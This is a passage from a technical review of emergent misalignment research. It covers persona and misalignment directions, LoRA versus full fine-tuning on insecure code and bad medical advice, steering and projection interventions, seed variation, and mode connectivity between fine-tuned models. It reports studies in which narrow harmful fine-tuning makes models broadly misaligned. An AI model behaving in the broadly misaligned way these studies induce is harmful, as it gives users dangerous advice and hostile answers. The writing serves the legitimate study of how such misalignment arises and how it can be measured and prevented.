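They first used the answers from which they had estimated the direction. Then they used 200 new answers, which the instruction-tuned model had written before any fine-tuning. They also built a second direction without any misaligned fine-tune, by prompting the original model to behave either evilly or ethically. The cosines for the instruction-tuned model at seed 0 were:

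| Edit | Persona direction, original texts | Persona direction, new texts | Second direction, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

The claim that LoRA on insecure code moves the model towards misalignment is true in the first column and false in the other two, so it depends on how one measures the movement. Full fine-tuning ends up lower along the direction than LoRA does in all three columns, so that result doesn't depend on any of the choices tested here.

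The original texts probably favoured LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from misaligned LoRA models, so the direction is not independent of the LoRA results. The sign of the cosine is more stable for the version of Qwen without instruction tuning, where LoRA also had a positive cosine on the new texts (+0.12) and full fine-tuning had a negative one (−0.18). The ordering is less certain for ranks 1 and 32, which are practically tied on the new texts and whose figures each come from a single seed.

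On the original texts, full fine-tuning on insecure code gave a negative cosine with the persona direction in all four seeds measured, averaging −0.073. Full fine-tuning on secure code gave a similar value, −0.065, so the movement away from that direction seems to come from full fine-tuning itself rather than from the insecure code.

The claim that LoRA builds its weight update along the misalignment direction held for only one of two directions, although the two are clearly related, with a cosine between 0.35 and 0.55 depending on the seed. For LoRA on insecure code, the share of the update along the persona direction was 3.7 times the chance value, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. Drake and Eberstadt predicted a similar concentration along the second direction, but no model exceeded 1.5 times chance.

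The persona direction also varies with the seed. Drake and Eberstadt estimated it from activations rescaled to remove their ordinary correlations. Estimates from two halves of one model's answers had a cosine of about 0.98, but estimates from separately trained models had cosines between 0.75 and 0.84. Resampling one model's answers would therefore have given a misleadingly narrow error bar.

### Adding the direction, removing it and training against it

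Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the persona direction has any effect of its own by taking it from a misaligned LoRA model and adding it to the activations of a model that shared only the original pretraining with it. Across three seeds, 2.8% of the recipient's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. They could not use seed 4 because that model gave too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction, so the result applies only to runs in which misalignment appeared.

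The effect also depends on which model is edited. In the instruction-tuned model before fine-tuning, adding the persona direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800, while adding the second direction at the same length produced 11.5%. The pattern reversed when the directions were removed from a different model, which had been fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. About 21% of that model's answers were misaligned. Removing its own persona direction from a band of layers reduced this to about 10%, but removing the second direction did not reduce it. A direction that can cause misalignment in one model may therefore not be necessary for misalignment in another.

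Next, they tried to prevent misalignment by subtracting the persona direction from the activations *during* full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They stopped the subtraction before testing. Misalignment went up:

| Model | No steering | Persona direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

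The increase occurred in all three seeds at each size. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose a shift of 1 along the direction fits the data best, and the researcher subtracts 4 at every step. The weights must then supply a shift of 5 for the net shift to be 1, and the extra 4 remains when the subtraction stops.

Projecting the direction out is different, because it also removes whatever the weights add along that direction. When Drake and Eberstadt did this at seed 0 during LoRA training on insecure code, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 4.4%. Two more seeds gave similar results. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast with the medical experiment to the data, because they think the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code but part of the solution for bad medical advice. But the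 two experiments also used different interventions, and Nadaf's projection eliminated misalignment during fine-tuning on harmful data. Projecting out the direction during the medical fine-tune would help separate the two explanations.

### Rank and training data

The rank of an adapter limits what it can learn, so changing the rank may lead training to a different solution. In Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison, the misaligned share of all answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. That comparison used one run at each rank, and five runs at rank 32 ranged from 0.1% to 5.5%, so the smaller differences between ranks could easily come from the seed.

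Rank is also hard to separate from how far training has gone. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the lowest and highest ranks at two other learning rates. Here are the six runs in order of their final training loss:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 19.6% |
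| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 1.7% |

Misalignment rises and then falls as the loss goes down. This could happen if an adapter first learns something general that helps a little with insecure code and later learns the specific skill. Each row has a single seed, so the evidence is only suggestive.

It might also explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained adapters of 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B, with three seeds each. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at around rank 50 and then fell, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found their highest rate at rank 1. In Cundy's runs, loss also fell steadily as rank increased, so both studies could show the same rise and fall, with the peak at different ranks.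 Cundy advises caution because the overall misalignment rate was only about 2% and two questions accounted for most of the effect.

But the loss can't explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. One fully fine-tuned model finished with a loss of 0.159, between the third and fourth rows of the table, and only about 3% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned.

The effect of the fine-tuning method depended on the data. Training on bad medical advice produced 25% misaligned answers with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning, with one run each. Full fine-tuning therefore does not always avoid emergent misalignment, although it largely did in the insecure-code runs.

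Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset to push training into other solutions. They found no strong runs that had a similar or lower training loss and were better aligned on broad questions. This is some evidence that such solutions are hard to reach by changing the schedule, but they may still exist.

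Variation between seeds can look like an effect of the amount of training data. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes adapters trained with one seed on four amounts of data, up to 2,600 examples. Their error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the data increased. With three new seeds, the average error was about 4% at every size. The new runs made many of the same mistakes, but mostly on the same difficult items at every size, so this agreement was evidence about the test rather than about the effect of a particular amount of data.

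### Random directions as controls

A random direction gives a null value for a steering experiment, just as a random update does for a cosine. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and counted how many of 115 prompts led to answers with unwanted code or insecure patterns. Syed then subtracted each fine-tuned model's average activation shift at the last layer. A control passed if it reduced the count by less than half as much as the real direction did.

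| Model | Count before | Count after subtraction | Random-direction control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 | Passed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 | Passed |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 | Passed |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 | Failed with one seed, passed with three |

The first three models also passed with a direction orthogonal to the real one and with a direction from the wrong layer. Syed then mapped directions from one model to another. Six of these reduced the count by 13 to 46, but each failed at least one control. Their effect may come from disturbing the recipient model in general rather than from anything the two models share.

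A model's own direction should pass this test fairly easily. Subtracting the average shift at the last layer moves the activations back towards those of the original model, so it should undo part of almost any edit. Subtracting a random direction does not move them back in this way. Passing therefore shows that the direction carries some of the edit's effect, but not that it represents misalignment.

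Gemma's result shows why one random direction is too few. If the real direction were no better than a random one, it would still beat all n random directions with probability 1/(n + 1). With four random directions this is 20%, and reaching 5% requires 19. The counts also vary without any change in the weights. When Syed generated answers from the same Llama adapter a second time, the count rose from 72 to 83.

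The seeds in the Gemma control appear to determine the random direction, not the training run. Syed seems to have trained each insecure-code adapter only once, so these results don't show whether a retrained adapter would pass the same controls.

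## Edits that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere

Two LoRA adapters with the same product BA give the same output on every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. Two runs with different seeds, however, usually produce different functions. If their scores match, it may be because nobody has tested the inputs on which they disagree.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training). This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on other inputs, because the procedure provides no way to identify the right one.

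Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, β measures how fast the disease passes from infected people to others, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and early case counts determine only that difference. A rate of 0.2 can come from β = 0.3 with D = 10 or from β = 0.6 with D = 2.5. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 6% with the second. More early counts would not distinguish the two pairs, but later counts would.

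A model can also fail on new inputs when nothing is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the doctors' judgement, so any model must use it to predict the training labels as well as possible, and every good run will have the same fault. When the problem is underspecified, the runs differ, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for variation between runs on stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour with specially chosen inputs.

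Researchers fine-tuned a large image classifier 30 times from the same pretrained checkpoint. Accuracy averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on images with severely distorted contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The spread was much smaller for some other distortions, such as changes in brightness, so a single stress test can easily miss the differences between the models.

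### A hundred fine-tunes of BERT

Language models can differ far more than this. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples.

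McCoy and colleagues then used a stress test called HANS. Some of its sentence pairs contain the same words in a different order, so a model that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that the first sentence implies the second. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Pair (the first sentence does not imply the second) | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
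| The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The first two rows show that whether BERT ignores word order after training on MNLI depends heavily on the seed. Someone who had trained only the worst run might report that MNLI teaches BERT to ignore it. In the third row, all 100 runs got the passive sentences wrong almost every time. By the rule for agreement between runs, it is unlikely that more than about 3% of runs with this recipe would do well on them. So one claim about how these models handle syntax can hold across nearly all the runs while a similar claim depends on the seed.

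D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained five copies of a larger BERT with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On a task that asks which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But on sentences that mention a profession, the correlation between a model's choices and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike, so some of the variation came from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

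More tests can rule out more models, but only if the tests measure different things. When D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 BERT models through a dozen stress tests for sentence inference, scores on one test were usually only weakly correlated with scores on another, so a model that passed a test for shared words could still fail one for negation.

### Base models that look alike before fine-tuning

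In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used 278 small transformers to study the effect of pretraining. The models learned about 5,175 cities from geometric statements, such as the distance between two cities, and never saw the coordinates. The pretraining runs differed only in their seed, and their final losses were all within 5% of one another.

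Yang and Park then taught every model to give the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the training questions, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new questions of the same kind, the median accuracy was 0.89, but on questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the boundary between good and bad.

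To find the cause, they trained two poor models to imitate a good model's activations at layer 5. After fine-tuning, these models scored 0.28 and 0.27 on the mixed questions. When the poor models were instead trained to imitate the good model's next-word predictions, their scores stayed at about 0.07, although their predictions had moved closer to the good model's. Two base models can therefore produce very similar text and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning data.

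The effect also appears in real language models, though it is smaller. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten public versions of Pythia-410M, which differ only in their pretraining seed, on facts about invented people and places. On questions that required combining two of the facts, accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

It's unclear how much of this variation remains in much larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models' predictions grow more alike across seeds late in training, while smaller models' predictions never do. That is encouraging, but Yang and Park's imitation experiment shows that similar predictions do not guarantee similar fine-tuning.

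Researchers can sometimes tell the candidates apart without new test inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on synthetic tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. However, ablation showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted, so a pattern can be a reliable sign of a rule without being the part of the model that carries it out.

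### Two ways to learn bad medical advice

Emergent misalignment raises the same problem. A dataset of bad medical answers fits both a model that gives bad advice only about medicine and a model that misbehaves on every subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of model and asked why ordinary training leads to the general one. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that the answer isn't obvious from reading the data.

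An earlier post on the work, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Soligo and Turner first tried to limit the bad advice to medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with a smaller share of bad data it learned neither behaviour well.

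They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical answers + λ · KL

The first term is the usual loss, which is low when the model gives the bad answers a high probability. The second is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' next-token probabilities on advice about other subjects, such as finance. It is zero if the edit changes nothing there. When λ is large, any change outside medicine is heavily penalized, while changes to medical answers carry no extra penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

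Soligo and Turner made a general and a narrow version of each of three kinds of edit: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The narrow steering vector is surprising because its effect is restricted to medicine, even though it adds the same numbers at every token, whatever the subject. The restriction must come from how later layers respond to the vector in different contexts, so nobody could find it by examining the vector alone.

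Whether an edit counts as narrow also depends on the tests. The general evaluation has only eight questions. Some edits trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to them, but misalignment appeared when Soligo and Turner scaled the edits up. Scaling up did not produce misalignment in edits trained with a stronger penalty, so Soligo and Turner used those in their comparisons. Without the scaling test, both kinds would have counted as narrow. The edits that passed it could still differ in other ways.

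### Comparing the two solutions

Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow edits in three ways.

**Loss at a given size.** They scaled each edit by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general edit had a lower loss than the narrow one, even with each at its best size, and its best size was usually smaller. They call this efficiency.

A commenter on the post objected that this result is unsurprising, because nobody should expect an extra penalty to improve the training loss. This seems right, since adding a restriction can never lower the minimum achievable loss. The result shows how much this particular restriction raises the loss, and another narrow edit, found by a different method, might reach a lower loss. A useful control would be to add a penalty of similar strength that is unrelated to misalignment and measure how much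 the loss rises.

**Robustness to perturbation.** They replaced an edit x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the length of the edit doesn't change. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new edit is 0.8x + 0.6y. As ε grew, the training loss rose faster for the narrow edit than for the general one in all three setups.

For the rank-32 adapter, this measure can depend on the choice of factors, because Soligo and Turner added the noise to B and A separately, and the same amount of noise can affect equivalent pairs of factors differently. But a steering vector, which has no such factors, gave the same ordering, so the choice of factors can't be the whole explanation.

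In slides from 2025, Soligo and colleagues report that the general edit changes predictions on pretraining data more than a narrow edit of the same size. They suggest that general misalignment is a more significant concept for the base model. But the penalty discouraged the narrow edit from changing the model's behavior on other subjects, and most pretraining text is presumably not about medicine. The penalty may therefore explain most of the difference.

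When Soligo and Turner removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow edit, the model became generally misaligned again. This is better evidence than a lower loss elsewhere, since training could still have stayed close to the narrow edit or moved to another narrow one. At least from these starting points, ordinary training leads away from the narrow solution.

One of the researchers suggested in the comments that a general rule fits purely medical data better because a narrow model has to recognise a question as medical before it gives bad advice, and its mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose a narrow edit gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 on 95% of the training questions, but only 0.01 on the 5% that it fails to recognise, such as a question about jaw pain that might be dental. A general edit gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5 every time. The training loss is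 the average of −ln p, which is 0.72 for the narrow edit and 0.69 for the general one, even though the narrow edit does better on 95% of the questions.

Another commenter doubted this, because language models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. If the explanation is right, the gap in loss between the two edits should be concentrated on the questions that seem least medical. Soligo and Turner could check this with the models they already have.

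The gap in loss also means that this is not a pure case of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues expect that when underspecification is the main problem, a requirement can be added without reducing performance on the original task. Here the requirement raises the loss, so the medical data give some reason to prefer the general edit. But if the explanation above is right, they do so only because this model recognises medical questions imperfectly, and the same examples might give no reason to prefer the general edit in a model that recognises them perfectly.

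### From what training prefers to what the data taught

The examples of bad medical advice contain no questions about other subjects, so they don't by themselves determine whether the model becomes misaligned in general. That also depends on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit its data over others. Efficiency and robustness are attempts to measure that tendency.

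One can reply that explanations of learning normally include the learner's bias. A child who hears "walked" and "jumped" may say "goed", and we say the child learned a rule from those examples, although a parrot would not have learned it. McCoy and colleagues note that people arrive at similar rules of grammar despite hearing very different sentences as children. When learners are this consistent, it is useful to say "these examples teach this rule", because it lets us predict what the next learner will do.

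There is some evidence of this consistency for emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues report in their slides that every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned. Zhang and colleagues searched for better-aligned solutions using 29 learning schedules and found none, though they tested only one model and one dataset.

But this reply makes the claim one about the data and the learner together, and changing the learner can change the result. Yang and Park kept the fine-tuning task fixed and got very different generalisation from different pretraining seeds. In a synthetic setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned data in pretraining. With more of it, the effects of later fine-tuning on one hard task spread further to other domains, and the ratio of misalignment there to misalignment in the trained domain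 rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Even the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made a large difference for insecure code.

It is also easy to be wrong about which feature of the data matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for instance by making bad medical advice the return value of a Python function. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a similar problem. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in response length, so "the good examples taught the model to behave" would have been a poor description of the result. When *An Emergent Mirage* equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and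 realignment.

The general solution may not be the same for every dataset. Soligo and colleagues found cosines above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of models trained on different harmful data. Li and colleagues confirmed high similarity between datasets in an advice format, but in Olmo-3.1-32B the directions for medical advice and insecure code had an average cosine of −0.04. Projecting the medical model's own direction out of its activations reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while projecting out the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. So the claim that training on harmful data finds the general misalignment direction is too broad, even for a single base model.

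A claim about inductive bias is more convincing if it predicts results in advance. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they have not tested whether their measures can predict results. One test would be to make a general and a narrow edit for each of many new datasets, measure both, predict which one ordinary training will resemble, and then run the training. The predictions would be informative only if some datasets led to narrow solutions.

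Li and colleagues made a different kind of prediction, based on how far the base model's activations on each of 822 questions were from its average activations on the training prompts. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated the correlations over groups of up to 20 questions at the layer that worked best, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. The result supports the view that generalisation depends on both data and learner, because the distances come from the base model and could be different with another one.

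In general, a researcher cannot work out what the data taught from the edit and the base model alone, because different data can produce the same edit. In the two-copies model, a run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (1, 0) if the two inputs are always equal. It also ends there if the data include an informal medical question that rules out every other answer. The base model and the edit are identical in the two cases, but only in the second did the data teach the model to ignore formality. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to look at the training data or train again from a different start.

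## Whether equally good edits are connected

Researchers can retrain a model from several starting points to get separate solutions, then blend the weights of two solutions in varying proportions and measure how well each blend performs. In some experiments, this has revealed differences between models that scored alike on every ordinary test.

### The barrier along a straight line

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the complete lists of weights of two trained models, and let L be the loss. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ moves in a straight line from the second model to the first. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

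barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

If both models have a loss of 0.2 and the worst blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.7. Two solutions are *linearly mode connected* if the barrier is close to zero. They are *mode connected* if any path joins them, straight or curved, along which the loss stays low. ("Mode" is another word for a trained solution.)

Researchers estimate the barrier from a grid of blends. *AlphaWiSE* (2026), for example, uses 11 values of α. It also notes that starting two runs from the same checkpoint does not guarantee a barrier of zero. Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead of the weighted one. The two formulas give the same result when the end losses are equal, but can give very different results when they aren't.

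### Two cases where connection misleads

In the model f(x) = abx with loss (ab − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give f(x) = x, with zero loss. Every continuous path between them, straight or curved, crosses a = 0, where the loss is 1.

If a and b are the factors of a rank-1 LoRA adapter, this is the earlier example in which averaging two participants' factors erased their edit. The product ab is 1 for both participants, so blending their products gives no barrier. Whether a barrier exists can therefore depend on whether one blends the factors or the products.

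A second hidden unit makes a curved path possible. Let f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and set both a and b to (cos t, sin t). As t goes from 0 to 180 degrees, both vectors move from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The loss stays at zero because cos²t + sin²t = 1. The straight line between the same two points still has a barrier of 1.

The two-copies model shows the opposite problem. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss, yet the model at (1, 0) responds only to medical content and the model at (0, 1) only to formality. The same can happen in any model whose output is linear in its weights, if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The loss at any point on the straight line between two solutions is then at most the weighted average of their losses, whatever the two solutions respond to.

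### From curved paths to shared basins

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that curved low-loss paths generally join separately trained networks. One way to find such a path is to keep the ends fixed and train a point θₘ that bends the curve:

(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θₘ + t²θ₂

Straight lines between the same networks often cross a region of high loss. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths usually appear when the networks share an early part of their training or when someone has aligned their weights to remove symmetries.

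In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but they did find barriers between classifiers trained from scratch, even when those started with identical random weights. This suggested that pretraining places a model in one *basin*, a connected region of low loss, and that fine-tuning keeps it there.

Alignment matters because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orders. In the two-unit model above, a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (0, 1) are the same network with its units swapped. Their midpoint gives f(x) = 0.5x and a loss of 0.25, but swapping the second network's units before averaging makes the two networks identical. Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that such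 permutations account for the barriers between independently trained networks. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues published algorithms for finding good permutations and removed the barrier between some image classifiers.

Barriers between models that do the same thing can be very large when the models are not aligned first. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares all 1,225 pairs among 50 transformers that solve a number theory problem with about 99% accuracy. The worst blend of each pair had an accuracy between 11% and 82%. The models computed nearly the same function, and the paper attributes the barriers to symmetries.

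Transformers have other symmetries besides neuron order, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses them to reduce barriers further. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) adjusted both models in a pair to minimize the loss along the line between them, using only changes that preserve each model's function. Barriers nearly vanished for language models with 160 million parameters and were small for models with billions.

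One of these changes rotates the entire residual stream and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A rotated vector then produces the same steering effect, so the cosine similarity between directions from two separately pretrained models means little until someone aligns their coordinates. Fine-tuned versions of one base model normally avoid this problem because they keep its coordinates.

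### BERT runs that fall into clusters

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether fine-tuned language models share a basin as Neyshabur's image classifiers did. From the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds, they took the five that did best and the five that did worst on HANS sentence pairs in which the second sentence reorders words from the first. They blended the weights of pairs of these models and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples.

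The good models were well connected to one another, and so were the poor ones. But large barriers separated the two groups, even though all the models came from the same pretrained weights.

Juneja and colleagues sorted the models into groups using the *convexity gap*, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Suppose both ends have a loss of 0.5, and along the line the loss falls to 0.2, rises to 0.45 and falls to 0.2 again. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5. The convexity gap is 0.25 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.45 between two separate low regions.

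Clustering by this measure gave two groups of MNLI models. The smaller group tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. The larger group used syntax, but often treated a sentence as implying any clause it contains, as if "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" implied that the doctor slept. A model's cluster predicted its performance on the reordered sentences far better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

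Juneja and colleagues needed HANS only to interpret the clusters. They found the barriers using familiar MNLI examples, on which the models' scores differ by about a point. Blending can therefore separate models that score nearly the same on a behavioural test, without any new kind of test input, though it requires access to the weights.

Neuron order is an unlikely explanation for these barriers. Juneja and colleagues ran Ainsworth's alignment method within each attention head, and it left the neurons in their original order, though it could have missed a better permutation. Insufficient training is also an unlikely explanation. On a paraphrase task with similar clusters, models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, and only those near the boundary tended to drift.

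More seriously, the two MNLI clusters also differ in accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, as Juneja and colleagues acknowledge, so the barrier might partly reflect how well each model learned the original task. Behaviour also varies gradually within a cluster, so cluster membership helps predict a model's strategy but does not establish it.

### Image classifiers that use different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled what their models relied on. They drew a small box on each training photograph, in a position that indicated the correct label. A network trained on these images learned to use the box's position, while one trained on images without boxes ignored it.

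Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if they are insensitive to the same changes in the input. These two networks are not mechanistically similar, because moving the box to a random position ruins the first one's performance and doesn't affect the second's. A curved low-loss path joined the two networks, but a straight one did not, even after neuron alignment. The networks along the curve did not all respond to the box in the same way. Lubana and colleagues also argue from earlier theorems that a network with enough spare weights always has some low-loss path between two solutions, however different their mechanisms. Finding a curved path is therefore not evidence that the networks at its ends work alike.

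They conjecture that if a barrier remains after accounting for all symmetries, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. Dissimilar models don't always have a barrier between them, though. They give linear models as a counterexample, for the same reason that applies to the two-copies model. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) don't refute the conjecture, because flipping both signs is a symmetry. But nobody can search every symmetry of a large network, so a barrier is convincing evidence of dissimilarity only if the search for alignments was thorough.

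The conjecture has a practical consequence for fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and trained them further on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the new model usually stayed linearly connected to the old one and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models and the new model ignored the box.

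They also designed a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the old and new models. In one comparison, 60% of the original training images had boxes and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them. The table shows accuracy on new images:

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in a random position | Helpful box on a random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
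| Barrier method | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

The other columns show that the first model still uses the box and the second does not, even though the two edits look nearly equivalent in the first column. But the barrier method also includes a separate term that makes the network represent images with and without boxes similarly. Lubana and colleagues removed each term in turn and found that both mattered, so the result doesn't show that creating a barrier is enough to change a mechanism.

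### Blending and merging LoRA adapters

Straight lines between independently trained LoRA adapters cross regions of higher loss, at least when one interpolates their factors. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on question-answering tasks and found that the loss peaked about halfway between each pair. Curved paths between the same adapters had lower peaks, and the peaks almost disappeared when the ends of the curve could move too. But a curve whose loss stayed flat on the training data did not reliably do well on test data.

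Blending two adapters can severely reduce accuracy. In *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on commonsense questions with two seeds, and an equal blend of their factors scored only 39%. Their CoTo method randomly switches off whole layers of the adapter early in training. Equal blends of CoTo adapters scored 79%.

These barriers don't prove that the adapters learned different things. Blending factors introduces the same cross terms as in federated averaging, which can weaken an edit even when both adapters have the same update matrix. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) therefore merges complete updates instead of factors.

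Starting values account for much of the difference between factors. On a texture-recognition task, at the lowest learning rate Zhuang and colleagues tried, ordinary adapters moved an average of 0.48 during training. Those from independent starts finished 1.70 apart, compared with 0.05 for those from nearly identical starts.

Merging adapters from different tasks gives another comparison between factors and updates. It doesn't measure a barrier in the usual sense, because each adapter has its own task and loss. Zhuang and colleagues report average accuracy over nine language tasks:

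| Model and training | Factors averaged | Updates averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary LoRA | 47.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, CoTo | 58.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, ordinary LoRA | 49.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, CoTo | 66.8% | 67.1% |

CoTo greatly improves merges that average factors but does not help those that average updates. This suggests that, in these merges, it mainly makes the factors more compatible. The figures for ordinary LoRA come from an earlier paper, so the set-ups may differ slightly. Zhuang and colleagues think compatibility is only part of the explanation, because CoTo kept its advantage on image tasks after they aligned the factors.

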